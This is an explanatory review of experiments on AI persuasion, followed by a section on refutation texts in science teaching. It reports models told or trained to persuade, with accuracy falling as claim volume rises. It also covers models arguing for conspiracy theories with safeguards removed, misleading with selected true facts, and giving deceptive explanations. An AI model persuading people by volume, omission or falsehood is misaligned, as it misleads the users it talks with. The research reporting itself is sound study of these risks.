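Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and how AI chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 people discuss a set of these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had minimal instructions to act as discussion partners. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, as a control group.

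About 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction and include some inconsistency, since people seldom give exactly the same rating twice. Views still moved significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues report that views moved less than in earlier experiments that instructed models to persuade, so the instruction seems to matter for political opinions.

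Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for both groups of proposals (p = 0.02 for politics and 0.01 for chatbots), and the control group showed no sign of it. So the models apparently changed people's views in somewhat the same way as balanced materials and discussion with other citizens.

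Participants' views grew closer together in the polls, where the standard deviation of their ratings fell by 0.13. After the AI conversations it rose by about 0.1, but that rise may have had other causes, because the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not measurably change in the conversations.

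Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. A simpler explanation is that participants in a deliberative poll read the same materials and listen to one another, while each person who talks with a chatbot has a separate conversation. If a model follows the user's interests, a conservative and a liberal may learn different facts, all accurate. They would then have less in common than two people who had discussed the issue together, even though neither received worse information.

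Agreement with a deliberative poll doesn't prove that a model informs people well. A model might give people important information that the organizers left out of the briefing materials, in which case it should move people differently. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and do not recommend training models to match the polls. They also measured attitudes, not knowledge, so a participant could have moved in the same direction as the citizens in a poll without learning any of the reasons.

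The six models had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated the conversations quite differently. GPT-5 scored lower than the other models on most of the qualities people rated, such as how compelling or enjoyable its responses were. Developers who rely on user ratings may therefore misjudge how much a model influences people. The models may have had similar effects because they were trained in similar ways. Even a model that isn't told to persuade has been rewarded during post-training for some kinds of answer over others.

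### Whether it matters that people know the aim

In the conspiracy experiment, most participants didn't know that the model was trying to change their minds. To test whether its success depended on this, Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group, compared with 10.9 in the standard condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

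Other experiments on disclosure have found larger effects. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. A model was instructed to argue against each participant's position on housing policy or on one of 15 other political questions. For participants near the middle of the scale, the model argued in a randomly chosen direction. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and "may present information in a biased or selective way". The warning cut the change in people's views by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent).

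The results are closer than they look. The disclosure in the conspiracy experiment reduced the effect by an estimated 16 percent, but the data are compatible with a reduction of more than half. In Orchinik and Rand's study, the model changed political views less to begin with, so the same drop in points is a larger percentage. On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced persuasion by about 2.1 points and the disclosure reduced it by about 1.8.

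There may still be a real difference, because participants learned different things. Costello and colleagues disclosed the model's goal, but in the same message they told people that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The warning instead gave people a reason to doubt that the evidence was complete. In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this did not significantly increase the effect of the general warning. The idea that a model might select its facts seems to have protected people more than knowing which side it would argue for. We would expect this from the Bayesian models of persuasion, because a listener can correct for one-sided evidence only if they know it is one-sided.

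Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political issues, which tend to have decent arguments on both sides. If someone thinks the Moon landings were fake, a verifiable fact about the flag is still a fact when it comes from someone trying to persuade them. Another experiment casts some doubt on this explanation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus of academic economists on issues such as rent control or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the consensus view in three rounds of conversation. The published version includes the instructions, which told the model to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasiveness but not to deceive anyone or make up evidence.

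Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources on the opposing political side. The strongest version of this message added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who received no message and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among those who saw the strongest one. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

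The direction of the bias mattered. A third group read that models have biases that AI companies try to correct, but wasn't told which side those biases favor. The model persuaded this group significantly more than it persuaded people who thought it was biased against their party. Costello and colleagues' disclosure gave participants no such reason to see the AI as an opponent.

People do not seem to be easier to persuade simply because they think they are talking with a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), a model argued against the unfounded beliefs of 955 people, some of whom were told it was an AI and others that it was a human expert. It was equally effective either way. Trust in AI still has some influence. Across three experiments pooled by Costello and colleagues, the conversations lowered belief by an estimated 17.4 points among people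 with high trust in AI and by 10.7 among people with low trust.

A warning can therefore protect people against one-sided persuasion, but it can also make them resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's model was instructed to be truthful, and their message about bias made it less able to correct a misconception. Costello and colleagues changed the model's instructions in some groups and what they told participants about its aim in others, and none of the other experiments combined the two changes either. A researcher could give half the participants a model told to inform and half a model told to persuade, and warn half of each group. If the warning reduced belief change equally for both models, it would be making people more skeptical without helping them tell an explainer from a persuader.

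People can be less persuaded without paying less attention. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, participants who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more, though the researchers had expected that those who thought ChatGPT was biased might write less or dismiss what it said. Someone who argues with every step of an account may understand it better than someone who simply agrees, but the researchers did not test how well participants understood the economics.

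## What happens when a model is told or trained to change beliefs

The model that informed Americans about conspiracy theories lowered their belief about as much as the model told to persuade them, but nobody had optimized either model for persuasion. Researchers from several universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested how much more a developer can change beliefs by optimizing for it. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues.

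The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant of a position chosen in advance. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect averaged 9.4 points.

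The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models made in more than 91,000 conversations. They could not grade the participants' final opinions as true or false, because most political positions have no agreed right answer.

### Selecting replies that persuade

One of the methods used a *reward model*, a second model that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's agreement would move. At each turn, the model talking with the participant wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. For example, if people's agreement had moved further after statistics than after questions in the earlier conversations, a reply listing five statistics would score higher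 than one asking a question.

This method raised the average persuasive effect of two open-source Llama models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on an average of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

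Ordinary commercial training made a bigger difference than the reward model did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times the computing power would add slightly less than 3.5 points.

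The reward model chose among replies without changing the talking model's weights. In *Towards strategic persuasion with language models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to change the weights. They built a game on the same theory as the example of the prosecutor and the judge. A sender model receives a claim to promote and writes a message about it. A receiver model, whose weights stay fixed, reads the message and picks one of seven stances toward the claim. The sender's reward is how far the receiver's stance moves toward the claim, which is very nearly the belief-change formula.

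A small Llama model trained in this way became about as persuasive in the game as much larger models, and it also did better against receivers it had not trained with. However, it learned by persuading another model. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and the reviewers found the receiver's changes of stance broadly reasonable. This is somewhat reassuring, but a message that persuades a small language model may have no effect on a person. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model had the advantage of learning from human reactions.

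### Why facts beat other techniques

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to persuade with facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The researchers also tried two methods from research on political campaigning. They told some models to appeal to the person's moral values, and others to draw out the person's own views before arguing, which is called deep canvassing. Both methods did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Giving the model information about the participant, so that it could tailor its arguments, added less than half a point.

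Models told to use facts were more persuasive than models told to be persuasive, even though the latter were free to use facts too. Apparently the models either lacked information about what would persuade people most or didn't use it. Of the eight instructions, the one to use facts produced the highest information density, and each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

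The researchers then compared all the combinations of model, training and instructions they had tried. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect among these combinations, and for 75 percent when they counted only commercial models. These percentages describe differences between versions of the AI and don't explain why one participant changed their mind and another didn't. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so longer replies or an air of expertise may have accompanied the claims and caused some of the persuasion.

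A later contest between AI systems and skilled people gives better evidence that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had several leading models and several kinds of human persuader argue for the same ten policy positions in text chats. The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and the best performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament by 5.6. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000.

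The researchers next tried to close the gap by helping the debaters and then by limiting the AI. They invited the debaters back and gave them a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. The 43 who returned made about 50% more claims than before, but were still 4.1 points behind the AI. The researchers also made the AI write like a debater, with replies of about 50 words that arrived after about a minute and a half, instead of its usual replies of almost 300 words, sent immediately. With these limits, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

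So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say, and there is little sign that it argues more cleverly. But the limits reduced both length and speed, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A teacher might not want this advantage. The paragraph about the Earth's tilt makes fewer than ten claims, and the learner's main task is to connect them. Someone given 37 claims in 15 minutes may have little time to work out how they relate to one another. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility of people "drowning in information".

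### More claims, fewer of them true

In the 2025 experiments, a model with access to web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent did. But accuracy fell when they told the models to persuade with facts. The table shows the four models in the last experiment. Each cell gives the average under the other seven instructions, then the average under the instruction to use facts.

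| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% | 66 → 72 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% | 71 → 80 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% | 67 → 79 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% | 66 → 75 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Multiplying the averages for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o suggests that a participant read roughly 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims under the other instructions, and roughly 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate claims when the model was instructed to use facts. Grok-3 made the most claims of any model, and more than half were wrong when it was instructed to use facts. It was still less persuasive than GPT-4.5, so the number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive a model is.

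The other methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's views by about 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

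The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. Across their conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The researchers suspect that inaccuracy is a by-product, which would make sense if a model that has to produce thirty facts about a bus subsidy uses up the reliable ones first. But the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the Llama test could easily have missed a persuasive benefit from false claims.

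The researchers measured agreement, the number of claims and their accuracy, but not understanding. No participant had to explain the policy, say what it would do in a new case, or give the best argument on the other side. The closest measure was agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", which at best shows whether participants felt they understood. As the table shows, agreement with this statement rose for every model when it was instructed to use facts, while accuracy fell.

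The contest with human experts produced a similar result. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. People who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to say their partner had lied or made things up. A developer who used the feeling of learning as a reward could therefore end up training a model to make many claims, with little pressure to get them right.

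### Arguing for falsehoods

The *International AI Safety Report* left open whether AI systems are as good at inducing false beliefs as true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0–100 scale, and how many of the model's relevant claims were false when it argued for the theory.

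| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The first two rows show no detectable advantage for the truth. GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it reduced it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards did little to prevent this. A model can't, on average, move a rational listener toward a fixed claim if the listener knows how it chooses its messages, but these participants learned only afterwards that the model had deceived them. In the first two studies, they also rated the model higher on argument quality and new information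 when it argued for the conspiracy theory.

Very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Some of this difference may reflect the scale, since the average participant started at 55 and had more room to move down than up.

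Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected its ability to argue against them. A change of instructions was enough to produce the kind of asymmetric persuasion that Forethought hoped for. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. In about 15 percent of cases, it refused or started to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

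When the truth-constrained model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64 percent as large as the standard model's. Costello and colleagues think it did this by *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead. For example, a model could correctly say that the flag in the film of the Moon landing seems to ripple, without mentioning the rod that held it out. A fact-checker would pass that statement. The researchers suggest that the truth of individual claims may be only weakly related to the truth of the conclusion they support.

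The last three rows come from a study in which the researchers explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than the other two models, yet it raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the idea that a persuader can do well without many lies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was also in the study, usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Some developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions.

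The false beliefs didn't last once the model's false claims were corrected. In another conversation after the first study's measurements, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, which is a sensible response to learning that one has been misled.

Even a short explanation from a model can mislead people. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half saw only the verdict, and the others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. Some verdicts and explanations were honest, and others were deceptive.

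*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that giving reasons made the deception more effective. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. People were less convinced by deceptive explanations of false headlines when the reasons didn't logically support the verdict, which suggests that they paid at least some attention to the argument.

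Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is less convincing because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one. The difference may therefore partly reflect how far ratings could move in each direction.

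The 2024 version also included trivia questions, whose labels are doubtful. Its example of a deceptive explanation is that a plane's black box is painted bright orange, which is true.

### Is persuasion by facts a kind of teaching?

In *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay about the 2025 experiments and a related study of voters, Tom Stafford argues that the results are good news for human rationality. The models persuaded people by citing evidence and making arguments, as anyone else would, and had no secret words for changing minds. Evidence and arguments also worked better than psychological techniques such as moral reframing. If people change their minds when they hear relevant facts, persuasion looks much like teaching.

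This view has considerable support. Evidence also accounted for most of the persuasion in the earlier conspiracy experiments. Accurate claims outnumbered inaccurate ones in almost every condition that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so many participants must have encountered true information that was new to them. A model arguing against conspiracy theories lost almost no persuasiveness by being honest.

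But the experiments show that people respond to what *look* like facts. GPT-4o used the same method to raise and to lower belief in mostly false theories, and was about equally good at both. Presenting facts is therefore not enough to make persuasion a kind of teaching. Otherwise, GPT-4o would have taught one group that a theory was true and another that it was false.

It isn't enough for all the facts to be true either, since a persuader can leave out the awkward ones. Someone who hears about the ripple in the flag but not about the rod is worse off than someone who has heard of neither. A model told to persuade with facts is much like Klenk's politician, who argues rationally only to win votes.

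An experiment could test whether persuasion by facts is mostly teaching or only resembles it. A model would argue for a housing policy with half the participants and against it with the other half. Researchers would then ask everyone the same questions about how the policy works and what it would do in a new case. If the persuasion is mostly teaching, both groups should do better than people who had no conversation, even on questions whose answers hurt the side they heard. If it only resembles teaching, each group should know the evidence for the side it heard but do no better, or even worse, on the other questions. None of the experiments discussed here included such a test.

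Stafford answers the worry about false facts by pointing out that books full of lies have existed for centuries, and people have not ended up believing just anything. He adds that persuaders compete with one another and that people will learn to trust models less if models start to spread falsehoods. The warning that cut political persuasion by about half shows that people can become more careful. But to withdraw trust from the right models, they have to notice which ones are misleading them, and in the experiments they mostly didn't. In the first conspiracy study, trust in AI rose whichever side the model took, and it rose slightly more among people whom the model had argued into a conspiracy theory. These were short, single sessions, so Stafford could still be right about the long run, when people have had years to discover some of the errors.

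Stafford says the loss of accuracy reminds him of bullshit in the technical sense, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. That seems right about the method that selected replies, because the reward model would rank a true reply and a false one equally if it predicted the same effect for both.

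## Refutation texts: teaching that works by changing beliefs

Science teachers also argue people out of false beliefs, as the models in the conspiracy experiments did. One of their tools is the *refutation text*, which states a misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give an example: many people believe that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, but this isn't true, because the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. For about four decades, researchers have compared such texts with *expository texts*, which explain the correct idea without mentioning the misconception. The writer of a refutation text openly wants to change the reader's mind, and many readers learn more as a result.

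### Why correct facts are not enough

When you throw a ball straight up, gravity is the only force on it after it leaves your hand, if we ignore the air. Gravity slows the ball, stops it at the top and pulls it back down. Many students already have a different explanation that sounds sensible. They think the hand gives the ball an upward force, which gradually dies away until it balances gravity at the top, and that gravity then pulls the ball down (diSessa, 2014, *A History of Conceptual Change Research*).

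Before researchers began listening closely to students, teachers responded to this kind of difficulty by simplifying or reorganizing their own explanations. diSessa calls this approach "Say it better" and points out that it treats the student as a blank slate. But a student who already has an explanation can fit new facts into it. If the teacher says that gravity pulls on the ball all the way up, the student can agree, because gravity does that in the student's explanation too. Similarly, some people hear that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons and conclude that the tilt brings their half of the planet nearer the Sun.

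Education researchers use the term *conceptual change* for learning that replaces or reorganizes existing ideas rather than just adding facts. They disagree about how much replacement it involves. If students' ideas form a coherent theory, a teacher has little choice but to argue against the whole theory. diSessa describes a rival view in which the ideas are loosely connected pieces and a teacher can keep the useful ones. For instance, the upward "force" in the students' account is roughly what physicists call momentum. The learner in Canada is also right that things get warmer closer to a heat source. A tutor could keep that idea and add that the Earth's distance from the Sun changes too little to matter much.

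### Four conditions for changing one's mind

The best-known account of conceptual change comes from Posner, Strike, Hewson and Gertzog (1982), who compared students to scientists. They argued that both keep their current ideas unless they have good reasons to give them up. diSessa lists their four conditions for conceptual change. The table applies these conditions to the seasons and shows which concern comprehension and which concern acceptance.

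| Condition | In the case of the seasons | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The learner is dissatisfied with the old idea | Distance can't explain why Canada is cold in January | Acceptance of the old idea |
| The new idea is intelligible | The learner can say how the tilt changes the angle of the light | Comprehension |
| The new idea is plausible | The learner finds it believable that slanting light could cause a winter | Acceptance of the new idea |
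| The new idea is fruitful | The tilt also explains why summer days are longer | Both |

Only intelligibility is purely a matter of comprehension. A historian who understands phlogiston theory finds it intelligible but not plausible. Fruitfulness involves both comprehension and belief. A learner has to understand the tilt account to see that it explains the long days, and seeing this also gives the learner a reason to believe it.

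By this account, a teacher who wants conceptual change has to work on belief from the start, by making the learner doubt the old idea. Posner and colleagues meant their conditions as a theory of when it is reasonable to change one's mind, not as a description of how students think or a plan for lessons. Many science educators organized their teaching around the conditions anyway.

### What the theory took from persuasion research

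In 1990, Strike and Posner conceded that motivation matters as well as reasons. Janice Dole and Gale Sinatra went further in 1998 with a model of learning that drew mainly on Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's research on the psychology of persuasion. Petty and Cacioppo had proposed that people can respond to a persuasive message in two ways. People who are motivated and able to think about the message weigh its arguments, and if they change their minds, the change tends to last. Others rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems expert or likable, and their change of mind is usually weaker.

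Dole and Sinatra applied this idea to students. In their model, lasting conceptual change depends on how deeply a student engages with the new idea. That engagement depends partly on how strongly the student holds the old idea, how coherent the old idea is and whether the student has a personal stake in the topic. It also depends on whether the message is comprehensible, coherent, plausible and compelling. Other people can also prompt this process. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, give the example of someone who considers new evidence on climate change because a respected friend has changed their mind on the subject.

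In the earlier example about the seasons, message A reported that astronomers agree about the tilt, and message B explained how the tilt works. On Dole and Sinatra's model, A would work mostly as a cue and B mostly by getting the learner to think. A developer might choose A if they measured agreement only at the end of the conversation, but B if they measured it a month later. The model applies the same psychology to teaching and persuasion, so it gives no reason to expect a system good at one to be bad at the other.

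### Bringing the old and new ideas together

Panayiota Kendeou and colleagues developed the Knowledge Revision Components framework, a more detailed account of what happens in the reader's memory. Beker (2017), in *Learning from texts*, explains its five principles using the seasons. First, people can't erase an idea from long-term memory, so the distance theory stays there even after a good lesson. Second, anything related to an idea can bring it back to mind, whether or not this helps. Third, the old and new ideas must be active at the same time. Fourth, the reader can then connect them in a single mental picture. Fifth, the two ideas compete whenever the topic comes up again, and the correct one has to win.

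A refutation text helps by placing the wrong idea next to the correct one and identifying it as wrong. The explanation that follows connects the correct idea to many other things the reader knows, so it comes to mind more easily. The old idea can still return in a setting that strongly suggests it. A student who has learned that Earth's tilt causes the seasons might go back to the distance theory while sitting by a campfire, where it is warmer closer to the fire.

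Beker tested the framework with short stories. In the refutation versions, a character stated a misconception, another character rejected it, and an explanation followed. The control versions left out the refutation and explanation. Both versions included a correct sentence, such as "The tilt of the Earth causes the seasons". One group of students read these sentences in 1.94 seconds on average in the refutation versions, and another group took 2.15 seconds in the control versions. Under the framework, the slower reading would come from interference by the old idea. But readers of the refutation versions had already read the correct idea in the explanation, which would make the sentence easier to read even without any difference in interference.

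### Two texts on the seasons

The tilt paragraph that both systems sent to the learner in Canada was an expository text because it never mentioned distance. Below is a refutation text on the seasons, next to an expository text that matches it as closely as possible.

| Line | Refutation text | Expository text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many people think that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun then. | Canada has a warm season and a cold season every year. |
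| 2 | This is wrong. | Farmers plan their work around them. |
| 3 | The Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, when Canada has winter. | The Earth is nearest the Sun in early January and farthest away in early July. |
| 4 | The real cause is that the Earth's axis leans and points the same way all year. | The Earth's axis leans and points the same way all year. |
| 5 | In June the northern half leans toward the Sun, and in December it leans away. | In June the northern half leans toward the Sun, and in December it leans away. |
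| 6 | Leaning toward the Sun does not bring it noticeably nearer, but it makes the light strike the ground more steeply. | When it leans toward the Sun, the light strikes the ground more steeply. |
| 7 | A beam that strikes steeply covers less ground, so it heats that ground more. | A beam that strikes steeply covers less ground, so it heats that ground more. |

Line 1 of the refutation text brings the distance theory to mind, and line 2 rejects it. The expository text uses these lines for neutral background. Line 3 gives the same fact about January in both texts, but only the refutation text adds that January is winter in Canada. A reader of the expository text could work out that the January fact is a problem for the distance theory, but would have to think of the theory first.

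In line 4, "the real cause" makes clear that the tilt replaces distance as the explanation rather than adding detail to it. Line 5 is the same in both texts and is the easiest to misread, because someone with the distance theory in mind will take "leans toward the Sun" to mean "gets nearer". Line 6 of the refutation text rules out that reading. Line 6 of the expository text is true and clear, but a reader could accept it and still think that distance is the main cause. Line 7 explains the mechanism in both texts.

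The refutation text is about ten words longer, so a test comparing the two might only measure the effect of extra length. Schroeder and Kucera checked for this by looking at the 18 comparisons where the two texts differed in length by less than 10 percent. Refutation had about the same advantage in those as in the others.

### How large the effect is

Two recent meta-analyses combine the results of experiments on refutation texts. Both report the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The last two rows of the table separate published from unpublished research, because positive results may be easier to publish.

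| | Schroeder and Kucera | Danielson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 44 comparisons | 71 articles, 294 effect sizes |
| Participants | 3,869 | 10,265 |
| Main effect (g) | 0.41 on learning | 0.37 on accurate beliefs |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.30 to 0.51 | 0.26 to 0.47 |
| Published work | 0.45 (journal articles) | 0.39 |
| Unpublished work | 0.11 (dissertations and theses) | 0.31 |

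If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 means that a typical reader of a refutation text does better than about two-thirds of the people who read something else. The true effect may be smaller. The effect in dissertations is close to zero, although that estimate is based on only six comparisons. A standard correction for missing studies lowered Schroeder and Kucera's main result to 0.28. They concluded that publication bias was not a substantial concern, which is fair if the question is whether refutation helps at all. Danielson and colleagues searched harder for unpublished work and found a smaller gap between published and unpublished studies, which was not statistically significant.

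Danielson and colleagues also found that refutation texts reduced inaccurate beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with other texts. They found no detectable change in attitudes or emotions, but only seven studies had measured each. They also found no sign that repeating a misconception commonly makes it more familiar and therefore more believable, as some researchers had feared.

The effect varies a good deal between studies. Danielson and colleagues estimate that a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. They tested 26 possible reasons for the variation, including the subject, the age of the readers and how controversial the topic was, and none explained it. They take this as a sign that the effect comes from something basic, such as having both ideas active at once. But this explanation is less well supported than the effect itself. The framework implies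 that refutation should help most when readers hold the misconception, yet it worked about equally well whether or not researchers had excluded people who already knew the right answer.

Some studies have found no advantage for refutation texts. In *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019) had 157 students read about ten topics, from star colors to inflation, and the style of the text had no direct effect on how much they improved. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, students answered questions and then read the correct answers with explanations. For half of the students, the texts also included a sentence stating a common misconception. Both groups improved by about 22 percentage points. Students who have just committed to an answer may not need the text to state their misconception, because the correct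 answer already contradicts it.

### A critique and a reply

Zengilowski and colleagues (2021) raised several doubts about this research in a critical review. Most studies used a single topic and a single pair of texts. A few subjects, such as Newtonian physics, evolution, vaccines and the seasons, accounted for nearly half of the articles. It was unclear how long the benefits lasted. Only 14 percent of the articles described experiments without a pretest. A pretest question about the seasons can itself remind people of the distance theory, so part of the text's apparent effect could depend on the test.

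Danielson and colleagues reply that the effect is similar in the physical, life, earth and social sciences. On the problem of testing beforehand, they calculated an effect of 0.37 from final scores alone and 0.36 from the change in scores. This comparison only partly addresses the problem, because many of the final scores came from people who had also taken a test beforehand. An experiment by Jin and colleagues, which Danielson and colleagues cite, addresses it more directly by giving the first test to only some of the participants. Those who took it did better, but refutation texts still beat expository texts.

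Zengilowski and colleagues also doubted that refutation texts are an effective way to teach science in schools. Danielson and colleagues call this a straw man, since nobody they know of wants refutation to be the main method. They would use it when students hold a misconception, perhaps to start a discussion. They also warn that correcting a misconception isn't always conceptual change. Someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility may understand no more about viruses or fertility than before.

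Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, addressed the doubts about topics and duration. They had 95 undergraduates judge six common misconceptions true or false. Each student then read refutation texts on three of them and expository texts on the other three. The two kinds of text were nearly identical apart from the refutation in the first paragraph. The students judged the statements again right after reading and two weeks later. The table shows how often they called a misconception true.

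| | Before reading | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Explaining the correct idea worked for many students, but refutation worked for more. Its effect faded a little over the two weeks but stayed clearly larger than that of explanation alone. In some earlier studies that Mason and Geller cite, beliefs had returned to where they started. Schroeder and Kucera found no sign of fading across studies, though only two of their comparisons included tests more than a month later.

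Students who found a text more surprising were more likely to give up the misconception. With each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise, the odds that they would do so immediately nearly tripled. Confusion made no detectable difference. The researchers measured surprise but did not vary it, so they couldn't tell whether it makes people pay more attention or only shows that they had noticed a conflict with what they believed.

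### Do readers understand more, or only believe differently?

A student who says that distance from the sun doesn't cause the seasons may have no idea what does. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment in which Lithander and colleagues corrected false beliefs about the brain in several ways. Some participants read the belief followed only by "This statement is false", and others also read an explanation. The statement alone reduced the false beliefs as much as the explanation did, and the effects lasted similarly well over a month. People corrected this way have a truer belief but no explanation to reason from, which is close to what Plato called belief without knowledge.

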